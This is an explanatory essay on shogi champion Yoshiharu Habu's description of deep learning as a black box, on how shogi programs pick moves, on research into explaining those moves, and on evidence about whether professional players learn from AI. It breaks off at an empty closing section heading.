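# Yoshiharu Habu on AI as a black box and the difficulty of learning from it

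## Who is Yoshiharu Habu, and what does he mean by calling AI a black box?

Yoshiharu Habu, born in 1970, is a Japanese professional player of shogi, a board game often called Japanese chess. He turned professional in December 1985 at the age of 15, won his first major title four years later, and in 1996 became the first player to hold seven major titles at once. In December 2017 he became the first to qualify for lifetime rank in seven major titles. Nobody has won more major titles (99) or more official games. According to the encyclopedia article *Yoshiharu Habu*, the board of the Japan Shogi Association, the professional players' organisation, chose him as its president on 9 June 2023. He has since left the post.

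Habu is also known in Japan for his remarks on artificial intelligence. In 2017 he called deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, a black box. Users can see what goes into such a system and what comes out, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. In the same conversation he said that professional players probably do not really understand the moves they adopt from software. He speaks as an expert user of AI, not an AI researcher. He used computers to prepare well before programs could beat him. *In the Age of Information* (Habu, 2012), a column for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, describes how he searched a database of about 80,000 games by player and by opening, and was shocked to find that games from the 1940s and 1950s already had a modern sense of speed.

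### Shogi and the programs that overtook its players

In shogi, two players each try to capture the other's king. Unlike in chess, a player who captures a piece may later put it back on the board as their own. Pieces therefore never leave the game for good, and the number of possible continuations stays very large. In a 2018 article on the company HEROZ, the Government of Japan put the number of potential moves at 10 to the power of 100 times that of chess.

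Programs took longer to catch up with professionals in shogi than in chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In October 2010 the program Akara 2010 beat Ichiyo Shimizu, who then held a women's title. Matsubara, who was in charge of developing the computer's side, recounted the match in *Professional Players versus Computer Shogi*. From 2011 top professionals and programs played each other regularly on even terms. Kosaku's *The Influence of the Evolution of Shogi AI on the Choice of Openings in Official Games* starts its eleven-year study in 2011 because several programs seemed by then to have come close to the best humans. Habu held two of the seven major titles at the time.

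The decisive games came in April and May 2017, when Ponanza, a program by engineers at HEROZ, twice beat Amahiko Sato, the holder of the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in shogi. No program had beaten a reigning Meijin before. Sato did not lose for lack of time. Kimura, a professional player for twenty years, recalled in his lecture *Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence* that the organisers had thought hard about the time limit. They judged three hours rather short for a human and six hours too tiring, so they settled on five, with a minute for each move after that. Kimura thought a human could show their full strength under those conditions.

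In *Differences of Feature or Mean Value Loss between AI and Humans in Shogi*, Fujita and Takeuchi (2024) took the programs' superiority as their starting point and examined how machine moves differ from human ones. By 2026 the strongest programs played far better than any human. The Asahi Shimbun reported that in the final league of that May's World Computer Shogi Championship, the program moving first won 83.9 percent of the time, raising concern that AI might find an unbeatable strategy for the first player.

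### The discussion of 7 July 2017

Habu made the black-box remark in the summer after Sato's defeats, during a discussion organized by Keidanren, Japan's leading business federation, which published it in its magazine in October 2017. *The Relationship between AI and People That Holds the Key to Society 5.0* covers how to bring AI into Japanese industry and daily life. "Society 5.0" is the Japanese government's name for the data-driven society that it hopes will follow the information society. Habu spoke with Yuichiro Anzai and Kenichiro Yamanishi. Anzai, a cognitive scientist who had studied human thinking and learning for some forty years, headed the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science and chaired the government's council on AI strategy. Yamanishi was chairman of Mitsubishi Electric and a vice chair of Keidanren. Katsunori Nemoto, a managing director of the federation, moderated.

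Habu first described how programs had become strong at chess, Go and shogi. Chess programs, he said, improved through large collections of human games and fast hardware. Go programs improved through deep learning, a technique from image recognition. In shogi, individual programmers published their code, others improved it and published it again, and the part that evaluates positions became very refined. People said the newest shogi program would beat one a year older nine times out of ten.

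Anzai then said that deep learning had contributed a great deal to shogi AI, and that the open question was how to apply it to other fields. Nemoto asked Habu to comment. Habu said such transfers were routine in board games, since shogi programs already used the search part of the chess program Stockfish, and then raised his concerns about deep learning.

Habu granted that the results were impressive, but said the problem was that the process leading to them is not visible. When a new technology spreads, he said, somebody normally has to explain to its new users how it works, and with deep learning that part is a black box. He concluded that society would need a mechanism or a person able to explain it properly.

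Habu was not talking about shogi programs in this passage. He had just told the others that shogi had developed in its own way, so reading his words as "shogi AI is a black box" combines two parts of the conversation. The distinction mattered more in 2017 than it does now. *A Method for Improving the Interpretability of Shogi AI Moves* (Hirose, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) describes shogi programs that use neural networks trained on large amounts of game data, which makes them much closer to what Habu was talking about.

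Habu's argument is also somewhat imprecise. He asks for an explanation of how the technology works, but his complaint is about how it reaches a particular result. An engineer can explain to a new user how a network learns from examples without knowing why it gave one answer rather than another in a particular case. The first kind of explanation was available in 2017, so if his complaint has force, it is because the second kind was missing.

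Later, after Habu said that shogi software was widening players' sense of which moves look beautiful, Yamanishi asked whether professionals understood why such a move was good before they played it. Habu replied that they probably did not, in the essential sense. He said they learn from being shown territory outside their experience, including some moves he thought a human could not play after a hundred years of thought. He added that programs pick the move that seems right in each position, one at a time, so their play looks inconsistent to humans and shows no visible strategy. He expected the unease about this to last.

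Habu said in the same discussion that human thinking is also hard to see into. When only people are involved, players cannot see how they themselves think and choose. He said that looking at their games from the AI's point of view had made their habits and weaknesses much easier to see. In his view, a program can help players understand their own play even if it does not explain itself.

### What Anzai and Yamanishi made of the remark

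Anzai said explicitly that a shogi AI cannot explain why it played a move, whereas people think in language and can. He was listing areas that AI research had hardly touched, including emotion, social behaviour and language, and he attributed the point about shogi to Habu's earlier remarks. Habu had said that the process in deep learning is invisible and that players do not essentially understand the moves they adopt. Anzai's claim is a fair inference from those remarks, but the wording and the explanation in terms of language are his own.

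Yamanishi applied the point to company management. He said that managers must be able to account for their decisions and that AI is poor at explaining, "as Habu pointed out", so he doubted that a company could rely on AI for accountability in its decisions. Over one afternoon, the remark attributed to Habu changed from one about deep learning to one about shogi programs, and then to one about AI in general.

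The magazine went further in a short summary printed under Habu's name, apart from the dialogue. It referred to a black box that is "impossible" to explain and called for a solution to the problem before society can accept AI. Habu never says "impossible" in the dialogue, so the dialogue is the better source for quoting him.

### Three claims inside one phrase

Calling a program a "black box" can mean at least three things: that its output comes without reasons, that even its makers cannfind the reasons, or that no human could understand them. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and would call for a different response.

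Habu's words clearly support the claim that users get no reasons, and in shogi that claim describes what the software displays. The developers Shiba and Noda, in *The Evolution and Frontier of Shogi AI*, define a shogi AI as software that takes a position and returns a recommended move and an evaluation value, a number showing how far ahead one side is, neither of which is a reason. Kameko (2017), in *Generating Shogi Commentary by Automatically Matching a Corpus with Game Trees*, a University of Tokyo thesis from the same year as the Keidanren discussion, noted that people were already using programs as teachers, although a program's search results are not always easy to understand. Human experts mostly use words to explain the game to amateurs, and Kameko set out to make a computer do the same.

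Habu addresses only indirectly whether AI's makers also fail to understand it. His view that society still needs a mechanism or a person able to explain AI implies that nobody, including the makers, was supplying the explanation in 2017. But he does not say that the makers had looked for the reasons and failed. Better evidence comes from people closer to the code. The trade association JASA (2017), in a review of a book by Ponanza's developer, quoted him as writing that AI was turning into "black magic", and that researchers had to accept it as something hazy that they did not properly understand. Anzai told the Keidanren panel that shogi programs play moves their makers did not expect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a move can surprise the person who wrote the program and still make sense to them after an hour's analysis.

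Habu did not claim in the discussion that no human could ever grasp the reasons. He concluded by calling for a person who can explain them, which would be odd if he thought no person could understand them. His remark about a hundred years of thought is about finding a move, which is often much harder than seeing its point afterwards. He came a little nearer to the claim in an interview about shogi software, Business Insider Japan's *Shogi Master Yoshiharu Habu Reveals How Deep Learning Is Transforming the Game* (2020), where he said that the computer's strength lies in calculating from more factors than an individual could cope with, but he was still talking about the amount of calculation. In *AI and the Unknown*, Habu (2026) tells players to make the logic behind a good move their own, which suggests he thinks they can hope to find it.

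The pessimistic reading has serious defenders outside shogi, though they too tend to be careful. In *The Future of the Trilogy of Artificial Intelligence, Science, and Humans*, the philosopher Uehara (2022) discusses the fear that AI whose workings people struggle to understand could cut humans off from science. Uehara writes that research on explainable AI is not guaranteed to succeed, but he does not call the task hopeless, and he expects AI, science and people to grow closer for the time being.

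In 2017, Habu held that users of deep learning get results without seeing how the system produced them, and that someone should explain the process.

### When and where Habu spoke

- **June 2012.** Habu's column on game databases, *情報化の時代に*. It shows how he used computers and does not discuss the opacity of AI.
- **7 July 2017, printed October 2017.** The Keidanren discussion, *Society 5.0の鍵を握るAIと人の関係*, in which Anzai and colleagues took up his black-box remark.
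- **February 2018.** Yamanaka and Habu (2018), in *人間の未来AIの未来* ("The Future of Humans, the Future of AI"), a book of conversations with the stem-cell scientist and Nobel laureate Shinya Yamanaka. Its catalogue summary includes the question of why shogi players lost to AI.
- **Around the middle of 2019, republished 28 July 2020.** The interview with Business Insider Japan. The article looks ahead to full operation of a game-recording system from April 2020, which places the conversation well before the date on the page. Habu called the software's evaluations "not absolute" and said that nobody had yet established a method for learning from AI.
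- **April 2026.** Habu's opening message for a magazine, *AIと未知*, on what happens to players when a game leaves the lines they have prepared with AI.

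## Why can a shogi program not say why its move is good?

A shogi program chooses its move by comparing numbers, without using or storing a reason that anyone could put into words. It searches through its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on. At the end of each line, it applies the evaluation function, which produces the evaluation value. Shiba and Noda compare the search to a human player's reading ahead, and the evaluation to a player's general sense of who is winning.

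A shogi program needs an evaluation function because it cannot follow every line to the end of the game, where the rules determine who has won. Shiba and Noda estimate that a full search would have to cover about 10 to the power of 220 positions, so programs stop early and estimate who is ahead. This is difficult because what matters changes during a game. As Habu told the Keidanren discussion, it may be better to hold many pieces at the start and to attack quickly near the end.

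### A worked example

In this invented example, the program has two possible moves, A and B, and the opponent has three replies to each. The program evaluates the six resulting positions. Positive numbers are good for the program's side.

| Program's move | Evaluation values after the three replies | What the move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| A | +120, −40, +300 | −40 |
| B | +60, +90, +75 | +60 |

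The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Move A could lead to +300, but a good opponent would choose the reply worth −40, so A counts as −40. The worst reply to B is worth +60, so the program plays B. Programmers call this method minimax. A real program repeats this calculation over many more moves, taking the highest number at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's.

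The program chooses B only because 60 is more than −40, and 60 is just the number that the evaluation function returned for the position after B. The program doesn't record that B protects the king or prepares an attack, even if B does both.

Many programs also use a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program examines B first and scores it +60. It then examines A and finds the reply worth −40. A is therefore worth at most −40, so the program drops it without evaluating the third reply. The program still chooses B, but a player who wants to know how bad A was gets only one good reply to it and an upper limit on its value.

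Kameko wrote in 2017 that the main shogi programs searched between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of positions, and that nobody could take in a whole search tree of that size.

### Where the numbers come from

Evaluation functions were easier to interpret when programmers wrote them by hand, choosing features such as piece values or king safety and deciding how much each should count. Kameko describes a chess system that used fixed rules to turn such features into commentary. This was possible because a person had chosen every feature and knew what it meant.

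Developers made shogi programs strong in a different way, by using combinations of pieces as features, such as a silver general with a gold general diagonally behind it, and letting machine learning set the weights. Kameko thought such combinations could help people understand a position, but that a person could not interpret them because there were too many and their weights were set automatically.

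Current programs mostly use neural networks, of two main designs. Suisho and tanuki- run on ordinary processors and use a small, fast network that Yu Nasu introduced in 2018. Its input is a list of 125,388 numbers, each standing for a king on a particular square combined with one other piece in a particular place. Only about three layers lie between this input and the final evaluation value, but every input has a separate weight for every unit in the next layer. A hypothetical layer of 100 units would need more than 12 million weights, and a developer who looked one up would not learn much about why a position was good.

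The program dlshogi runs on graphics processors and uses a much deeper network, of a type that engineers developed for recognising images. It receives the position as 104 black-and-white pictures, which show where each kind of piece stands and which captured pieces each player holds. It returns a probability for each move and an estimated chance of winning. Its search also differs from the worked example. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of Q + U, where Q is the estimated chance of winning after that move and

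U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move).

Here P is the probability that the network assigns to the move, and c is a constant. U is large when P is high and the search has seldom tried the move, and it shrinks as the search returns to that move. The program therefore spends most of its time on promising moves, but its final choice still depends on numbers from a network.

According to Shiba and Noda, the small networks allow a faster search but judge individual positions less accurately, and people consider them stronger in the endgame. Programs like dlshogi search more slowly, judge positions better and have a reputation for strong openings. Shiba and Noda class both designs as deep learning, although they call the small network shallow. Habu's 2017 complaint about deep learning therefore applies to both, though less obviously to the small one.

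Developers also use large deep-learning networks to train small ones. They have programs with small networks play each other, use a deep-learning network to rate the positions, convert its estimates of the winning chances into evaluation values, and train a small network to reproduce them. When the small network then gives a position +60, part of the reason is that it was trained to match a larger network's ratings.

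In the opening, a program may look up its move in a stored table instead of calculating it. Developers build these tables largely from games that programs play against themselves. One entry that Shiba and Noda show gives 96 percent to one pawn move and 2 percent to another, and the program's reason for playing the first is its higher percentage.

### What users see

Analysis software usually shows a main line, the sequence of best moves for both sides, as well as the recommended move and its value. Kameko gives the example of ShogiGUI, a free program. A player loads a finished game, and the software shows the value of each position, a rating of the move played and the expected continuation. Kameko considered this very useful for study but no substitute for a human teacher, because users need some skill at shogi and some knowledge of programs to work out the reason for a value.

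The main line is evidence that a move is good. In the invented example, it would consist of B and the reply worth +60, and a player could check that this reply does no serious damage. But the line would not show what makes the resulting position good, or why the other two replies are worse for the opponent. It also would not help much in a similar position with one pawn on a different square. An explanation would have to identify what B depends on, so that the player could tell whether B still works in the new position.

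Forced checkmates are an exception. If the king is lost whatever the defender does, the moves show why the attack works, so nobody needs to trust an evaluation function. But most decisions in a game come long before that point.

Programmers can also set up a search to answer some useful questions. The program GPS Shogi posted commentary on Twitter during professional games, using ready-made sentences. To show viewers what a move threatened, its developers had it search as if the same player could move twice in a row. They also had it look for checkmates that would appear if a player held extra pieces, to show which pieces the opponent could not safely give up. Kameko points out that a program does not normally search two moves in a row for one side when choosing a move.

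On broadcasts, professionals do much of the explaining. Kameko noted that top players had begun to interpret the programs' moves and values for viewers. This partly meets Habu's call for a person who can explain AI, but the professional has to find the reason independently, and that reason may have little to do with how the program produced the value.

### Why the play seems to have no plan

The design of shogi programs supports Habu's remark that they choose one move at a time. For both kinds of network, Shiba and Noda describe inputs that contain the current position but no record of how the players reached it. So a program that moved a silver forward to attack on the left is not bound to continue that attack on its next turn.

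The program can still look far ahead, because each number it compares may come from a position many moves later. Apart from the rules about repeated positions, the best move in shogi depends only on the current position, so the program loses nothing by abandoning an earlier idea for a better one. People keep to plans partly because they cannot recalculate everything at each move. When they follow a program's games, they lose a familiar way of making sense of a series of moves.

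Human players seem to rely on continuity. Ito, Matsubara and Grimbergen (2004) asked shogi players of different strengths to think aloud while solving problems, and recorded their eye movements. Strong players seemed to understand a position through what came before and after it, as well as through the arrangement of the pieces. The researchers suggested that experts may remember patterns in time as well as the patterns in space already known from chess research. Stronger shogi players also read ahead further and considered more moves, whereas earlier studies had found that chess experts did not necessarily do so.

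Work on predicting human moves offers similar evidence. Fujita and Takeuchi cite a 2017 experiment by Kinebuchi and Ito, who added a measure of "flow" to a program's evaluation and search and found that the program matched human moves more often. In their own study, Fujita and Takeuchi compared games by programs and people of similar strength, well below the level of the best programs. In the opening, captures made up 12.4 percent of the programs' moves and 8.9 percent of the humans', which they took as a sign that programs bring the pieces into contact earlier. They left flow for future work, so their figures show a difference in style but not whether programs lack continuity.

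Habu also told the Keidanren panel that AI could not be creative in one particular way, because a creative idea often looks bad at first. A program might score it at −300 or −500 and drop it, he said, although in real games a move's score can stay negative for ten or twenty moves before the move turns out well. This fairly describes what happens when the benefit lies beyond the end of the search. It is less convincing as a permanent limit, because a program that searches far enough will reach the good position and pass its value back to the first move.

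### Can players explain their own moves?

Anzai says people can explain themselves because they think in language, but Habu says players cannot see how they choose their moves. Both could be true, since a player may be able to give a reason without knowing whether it was the real one. Still, people and programs differ less on Habu's account than on Anzai's.

Earlier experiments had shown that strong and weak shogi players think differently, but not how experts manage to play so well. Ito and Matsubara (2004) therefore interviewed Habu for *The Thought and Cognition on the Verbal Data of Shogi Experts*, and drew new findings from his answers about how an expert thinks, perceives a position and learns. A top player can evidently say a good deal about his own thinking, which supports Anzai's view. However, an interview records only what the player believes about his thinking. Thinking aloud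 is somewhat better evidence because the player speaks while choosing a move, though he may still put only part of the process into words.

Brain research gives a further reason for doubt. Asia Research News' *Revealing how experts' minds tick* (2011) describes a study in which professional shogi players responded to positions by intuition. They recognised the pattern in a brain area called the precuneus, and the signal then passed to the caudate nucleus, deep in the brain, for a response. If a professional finds a move this way, the verbal reason probably comes afterwards. The study concerns quick, intuitive choices, though, and a player who spends an hour on a move may well reason partly in words.

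A human player's reasons are useful even when they are incomplete, because others can test them on the board. If a player says a gold general had to move to keep out the enemy rook, others can put the gold back and see whether the rook gets in. They can also look for the same danger in other games. They can test an evaluation of +60 only by running another calculation.

### Attempts to supply the missing reasons

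Some researchers have tried to get programs to produce commentary like a professional's. Kameko's thesis used games from two professional competitions, with comments written by people. The system first had to work out which moves each comment referred to. It listed the legal ways the mentioned moves could fit together, then used a shogi program's search to choose among them. It built the right tree of moves about 80 percent of the time.

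Next, Kameko trained a model to predict which moves a human commentator would discuss. These were not always the program's best moves, because a tempting mistake may also deserve a comment. Finally, a neural network turned the chosen moves into sentences. The sentences read like shogi commentary, but Kameko judged that their content did not yet match that of human experts.

Later language models wrote better commentary. In *A Method for Generating Shogi Commentary That Considers Its Components*, Sasaki and Seki (2024) argued that the lines of play and values shown on shogi broadcasts are not enough to serve as commentary. They sorted comments by component, such as a line of play, the name of a castle (a defensive formation around the king) or a judgement of who was ahead. They trained T5, a language model from Google, to write new comments, using about 700,000 existing ones linked to positions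 and moves. For several of these components, its comments were as good as those written by people.

That is a clear advance on 2017, but naming a castle correctly is easier than explaining why a move works. Both projects also trained their systems on what people had written about games, so the systems learned to give the reasons a human commentator would give. Such a comment can be true and helpful to a beginner, but it may not explain why the program preferred the move. The same doubt applies to the reasons language models give for their own answers.

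Other research starts from the values the program calculates. In chess, researchers removed one piece at a time and measured how the value of the chosen move changed, then coloured the board to show which pieces mattered. In 2018 Nakayashiki and Kaneko studied shogi with methods that trace a value back through the network to the parts of the position that influenced it most. Hirose and colleagues objected that a coloured square shows where to look but not what is important about it, which is difficult for beginners.

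Their 2023 method produces short statements instead. It makes many altered versions of a position by removing pieces, swapping them or shuffling several at once, and discards any that break the rules. For each version, it measures how far the program's preference for the chosen move falls compared with the other moves, and gives that fall less weight if the change also upset the ranking of those other moves. A feature of the board gets a high score if the weighted fall is larger when that feature changes than when it stays the same.

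In one example, a horse (a promoted bishop) moves next to the enemy king's defences and forces checkmate in three moves. The method's top feature was that the defender did not control the square where the horse landed, so nothing could capture it. Another was that a nearby square was empty, which allowed the horse to give check. A player could apply both points in other positions, so they come close to an ordinary explanation.

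The method works with any program that gives values to moves, and the researchers tried it on both Suisho and dlshogi. In a second example, almost all the leading features concerned the same promoted rook, so the list was repetitive. In a test on 500 positions from professional games, the researchers started from an empty input, added features in order of importance, and measured how strongly dlshogi then favoured the original move, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new method scored 0.256, far below the 0.663 of their earlier one.

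One reason is that moving a piece changes several features together. A pawn that leaves its square also stops controlling the square in front, and the method cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The test also suited the earlier method, because both switch dlshogi's inputs on and off individually. But the earlier method has a serious weakness. It can create impossible positions with two pieces on one square, and it is unclear how reliable the network's outputs are for those positions. Neither score measures whether a player would understand the output or play better after reading it.

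Anzai's statement that a shogi AI cannot explain its move therefore remains true of the playing program itself, but it is too strong if it means that nobody can get reasons out of one. Feature scoring can recover some of what a choice depended on, most clearly in short tactical positions, and language models can write a readable comment. These methods do not yet both explain in words why a quiet middlegame move is good and show that this reason raised the program's evaluation of the move.

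## Can people learn from moves that nobody explains?

Players can learn a good deal from unexplained moves, but how much depends on what counts as learning. A player who copies a move can repeat it when the same position comes up. A player with a feel for positions can find good moves in unfamiliar ones, perhaps without knowing why they are good. A player who understands the reason for a move knows what it depends on, and therefore when it will fail. Research on professionals gives good evidence that they copy moves, fair evidence that their feel for positions improves, and much less evidence that they understand the reasons.

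### Habu's view from 2017 to 2026

In the Keidanren discussion of July 2017, Habu said that players get stronger by polishing their sense, their ability to tell at a glance whether a position has a good or bad shape. Software keeps showing them moves they would have ruled out, so they come to accept a wider range of shapes. He added that programs can play each other at one game a second. Most of those games mean nothing to a person, but a few contain brilliant ideas, and some of these turn out to be standard openings from 50 or 100 years ago.

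Habu was less sure that software would help players. *Junior High School Prodigy Saves Shogi* (2017), from the Foreign Press Center Japan, summarizes a magazine interview he gave that summer about Sota Fujii, a teenage professional who had just won 29 games in a row. Habu said that nobody knew the best way to use software, what harm it might do or how much it would benefit people. Fujii had begun to improve rapidly about a year before the interview, when he started studying with software, though a prodigy of that age might have improved quickly anyway.

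In a 2018 television documentary, which a student translated in Radel's *Yoshiharu Habu and the A.I. Generation* (2018), Habu warned against treating programs as absolutely correct. He argued that each year's software soon becomes obsolete, so the current version must have faults too. His argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a human can spot those faults during a game.

Habu may have learned from unexplained moves in one game shown in the documentary. Playing Amahiko Sato for the Meijin title, he moved his king when he could have defended it with a captured silver general. The evaluation value on the broadcast swung from −660 to +580 in his favour, and he went on to win. The program had apparently undervalued the move, though a longer search might have found it.

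Until a few years before Business Insider Japan interviewed him, around the middle of 2019, Habu had used software only to confirm checkmates. By the time of the interview, he also consulted its evaluations of games that interested him. He said that in quite a few cases, following more than a dozen suggested moves had ended badly. One likely reason is that a program's evaluation assumes strong play from then on, so a player who follows its suggestions may reach a position that is good only for someone who can find the strong moves that come next.

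*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) describes a similar problem with chess programs, or engines. They often recommend sequences of moves that most people cannot follow, which limits the practical value of their evaluations. The problem is worst for non-experts, so it applies less to Habu than to an amateur.

Habu also said in the 2019 interview that it would take five to ten years to establish a method of learning from AI, and that younger players would probably find it easier. That would be between 2024 and 2029. In April 2026 he wrote that he was still finding the right way to use AI by trial and error.

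In the same piece he compared two ways of reaching a difficult position to climbing a mountain. Before AI, players built up their own thinking, like climbers going up one step at a time. Players who leave the thinking to AI are like climbers dropped by helicopter at about 1,000 metres and told to start from there. When an opponent plays something unexpected, these players no longer know where they are or which way to go, and even experienced professionals become more likely to make mistakes.

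Habu said he was not arguing that AI weakens human thinking. He thought that people who bring their own questions and keep testing them against AI might learn in six months what once took five years, though he offered no data to support this. He also suggested practising without AI, for example by arguing over a position with other people and making mistakes together.

When Habu said in 2017 that players learned from moves they did not essentially understand, he was describing what they did. That relaxed view does not necessarily conflict with his 2026 advice about what players should do.

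### Copied openings

Copying is easiest to see in the opening. Kosaku counted the openings in official games from April 2011 to March 2022, between 2,370 and 2,775 games a year. Programs had little visible influence before 2015. Most of them had learned from human games and played the professionals' own openings, so professionals had little new to copy from them.

In May 2017 Ponanza Chainer, a later version of Ponanza, won games at the World Computer Shogi Championship with gangi, a set-up from the Edo period (which ended in 1868) that professionals had largely abandoned. Gangi leaves the king lightly guarded but free to escape to either side. Kosaku found 23 gangi games in the year to March 2017 and 120 in the year after, most of them played after the championship. This supports Habu's remark in July 2017 that programs were reviving old openings.

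Players also dropped openings that programs rated poorly. The side pawn capture appeared in 420 games in the year to March 2016, but only 94 in the year to March 2022.

But professionals did not copy everything. Several strong programs rate a player's position 100 to 200 points lower if the player uses a ranging rook, which means moving the rook sideways early in the game. By Kosaku's counts, ranging-rook openings fell from 52 percent of official games in 2011–12 to 42 percent in 2015–16. Most of that fall came before programs had much influence, and the share then stayed between 40 and 46 percent.

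Kosaku suggests that a small early disadvantage matters less in these openings because the games last longer and people make mistakes. In the year to March 2022, Fujii's games in the main openings without a ranging rook averaged 95 to 108 moves, depending on the opening. The games of Tatsuya Sugai, a ranging-rook specialist, averaged 106 to 146. Two players are not much evidence, but the argument gives a reason why a program's best opening may not be the best one for a person. Kosaku's counts cannot show whether players understood the openings they took up, or whether they copied them from programs or from each other.

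In *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity*, Yamamura and Hayashi (2022) analysed the results of 88,788 professional shogi games from 1968 to 2019, treating 2013–2019 as the AI period. They measured natural ability by the age at which a player turned professional, since the best players usually start young. Players who turned professional young had a smaller advantage in the AI period than between 1990 and 2012, and they concluded that AI can substitute for natural ability. They quote Akira Watanabe, a leading player, as saying that a standard line once took about ten years to establish and now took a day, and that the gap between players had narrowed because anyone could use AI.

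This would make sense if weaker players were copying strong moves, but the data do not record who used AI. The starting date is also doubtful, since Kosaku saw little effect on openings until 2015.

Yamamura and Hayashi also concluded that players' results now decline faster with age, but the evidence for this is weak. Their model has one term for the decline and another that makes it level off later in life. For players of all ages, the first player's levelling-off term was 0.006 both before and after 2013. With only 12,499 games in the AI period, it was no longer statistically significant, so they left it out of their simulated curve, which makes the curve steeper even if AI had no effect. They also report that only high-ability players declined faster, but their text and the headings of their results are inconsistent about which group had high ability.

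### Better judgement after the opening

Researchers know more about judgement in Go, a game in which players surround territory with stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, to score each move:

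quality = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move).

If KataGo's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's move gives 52 percent, the player's move scores 97.

Move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points on average. New moves, those that made a game differ from every earlier game in the data, improved by about 1.1 points. They had scored 0.6 points below familiar moves before AlphaGo, but only about 0.1 below afterwards. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

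Shin and colleagues ran several tests to see whether memorisation could explain the improvement:

- They removed the 40 percent or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 percent of games had left every known sequence, yet quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's best moves. These replies improved as well.
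- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the data, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. Human play still became more novel after it.

These results make it unlikely that players only memorised moves, but some memorisation is still possible. When a move differs from KataGo's first choice, the player may still have learned it from another program. The whole board may be new by move 21, but players can memorise a sequence for one corner and use it in many games. The study covers only the first 60 moves and does not claim to prove that AI caused the improvement.

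*Matilda* (2026) offers another test of memorisation. It describes a model that predicts human moves by using a network that imitates people, then reordering the candidate moves with a program's search. The search helped about equally with professional games from 2014–15 and from 2025, and hardly at all with amateur games. If professionals now mostly recited program moves, it should have helped more with the recent games. The test is not conclusive, because the imitation network takes account of a game's date and may already predict popular memorised moves, which would leave little for the search to add.

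Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked much further into the game and measured how strongly different parts of the board depended on one another. KataGo estimated who would end up controlling each point. The researchers then tried many random placements of one extra stone and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas changed together. From these links they calculated a single number called tension, which is high when one move can affect several parts of the board at once. They averaged tension across games at each move and added up the averages for the first 200 moves.

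Tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026, peaking in 2016–2019 and then staying high. Since 2016, professionals have come close to the tension level of Leela Zero, another strong program. Across human ranks, stronger players produce less tension than weaker ones, so general improvement does not explain the rise. Professionals now play slightly closer to the previous move than they used to, whereas the mixed group of tournament programs in the study plays farther away, so professionals did not simply adopt the programs' spacing.

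The rise in tension therefore suggests a changed feel for positions more than memorised openings. But it began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so it is hard to attribute all of it to AI. Players can also enter more complicated positions without being able to say why they are good.

### Teaching ideas through examples

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, came closest to testing whether experts can grasp an idea that nobody has put into words. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers compared lines of play that it preferred with lines that it rejected, and looked for a pattern v in the network's internal numbers such that

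v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. Here z⁺ stands for the network's internal numbers along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along the rejected one. The pattern therefore has to be at least as strong in the line that AlphaZero chose. For moves meant to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also looked for patterns that used as few of the network's numbers as possible. They kept those that helped another AI system to learn and that contained information missing from human games. Finally, they found several chess positions to illustrate each one.

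In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue attacking the king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back so that its pieces can regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives the opponent time, but it is the only plan that keeps the advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves and were tested again. They became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, concluded that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lack, but that people can learn it. This is evidence against the view that no human could understand the reasons for a program's moves.

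The study had only four participants and compared them with their own earlier performance. A grandmaster who has just seen several surprising solutions may start looking for surprising moves without having learned the idea behind those solutions. The researchers also found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying. The grandmasters may therefore have gained something between a feel for positions and a reason they could state.

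Shogi players also face a harder task than these grandmasters did. The researchers grouped positions that depended on the same idea, whereas a player at home gets a recommended move for whatever position is on the board. Grouping examples this way could be part of the method that Habu said was missing.

### When preparation runs out

The 2018 documentary follows Masayuki Toyoshima, who ran into the kind of trouble that Habu later described. Toyoshima had played more than a thousand practice games against software and had stopped attending study groups with other professionals. He won the first game of that year's match for Habu's Kisei title. After 42 moves, he had used 11 minutes and Habu had used 53.

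In the fourth game Toyoshima again played quickly from preparation, until Habu placed a pawn deep in his territory at move 63. Toyoshima had studied the position many times but had not expected Habu to take the risk. He spent 32 and 49 minutes on two of his next moves. Later, short of time, he chose the wrong one of two squares for a knight and lost.

Toyoshima then cut back on software study and won the deciding game, partly through a rook move that Habu said did not feel like an idea from software. The story fits Habu's warning, but Toyoshima had already trained with software for years, and he may have played better because he was more relaxed.

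Research on Go gives mixed evidence. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced positions, human errors increased steadily through the late middlegame, while programs' errors seemed to stay low. This suggests that people still struggle in the complicated positions they now enter, but not that studying with AI caused the errors. Shin and colleagues found that players had become better at replying when opponents left the program's best line. If AI study generally left players lost at such moments, their replies should have become worse. However, a move that KataGo would not choose may not surprise a human, so Habu could still be right about truly unexpected positions.

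### What teachers and explanations might add

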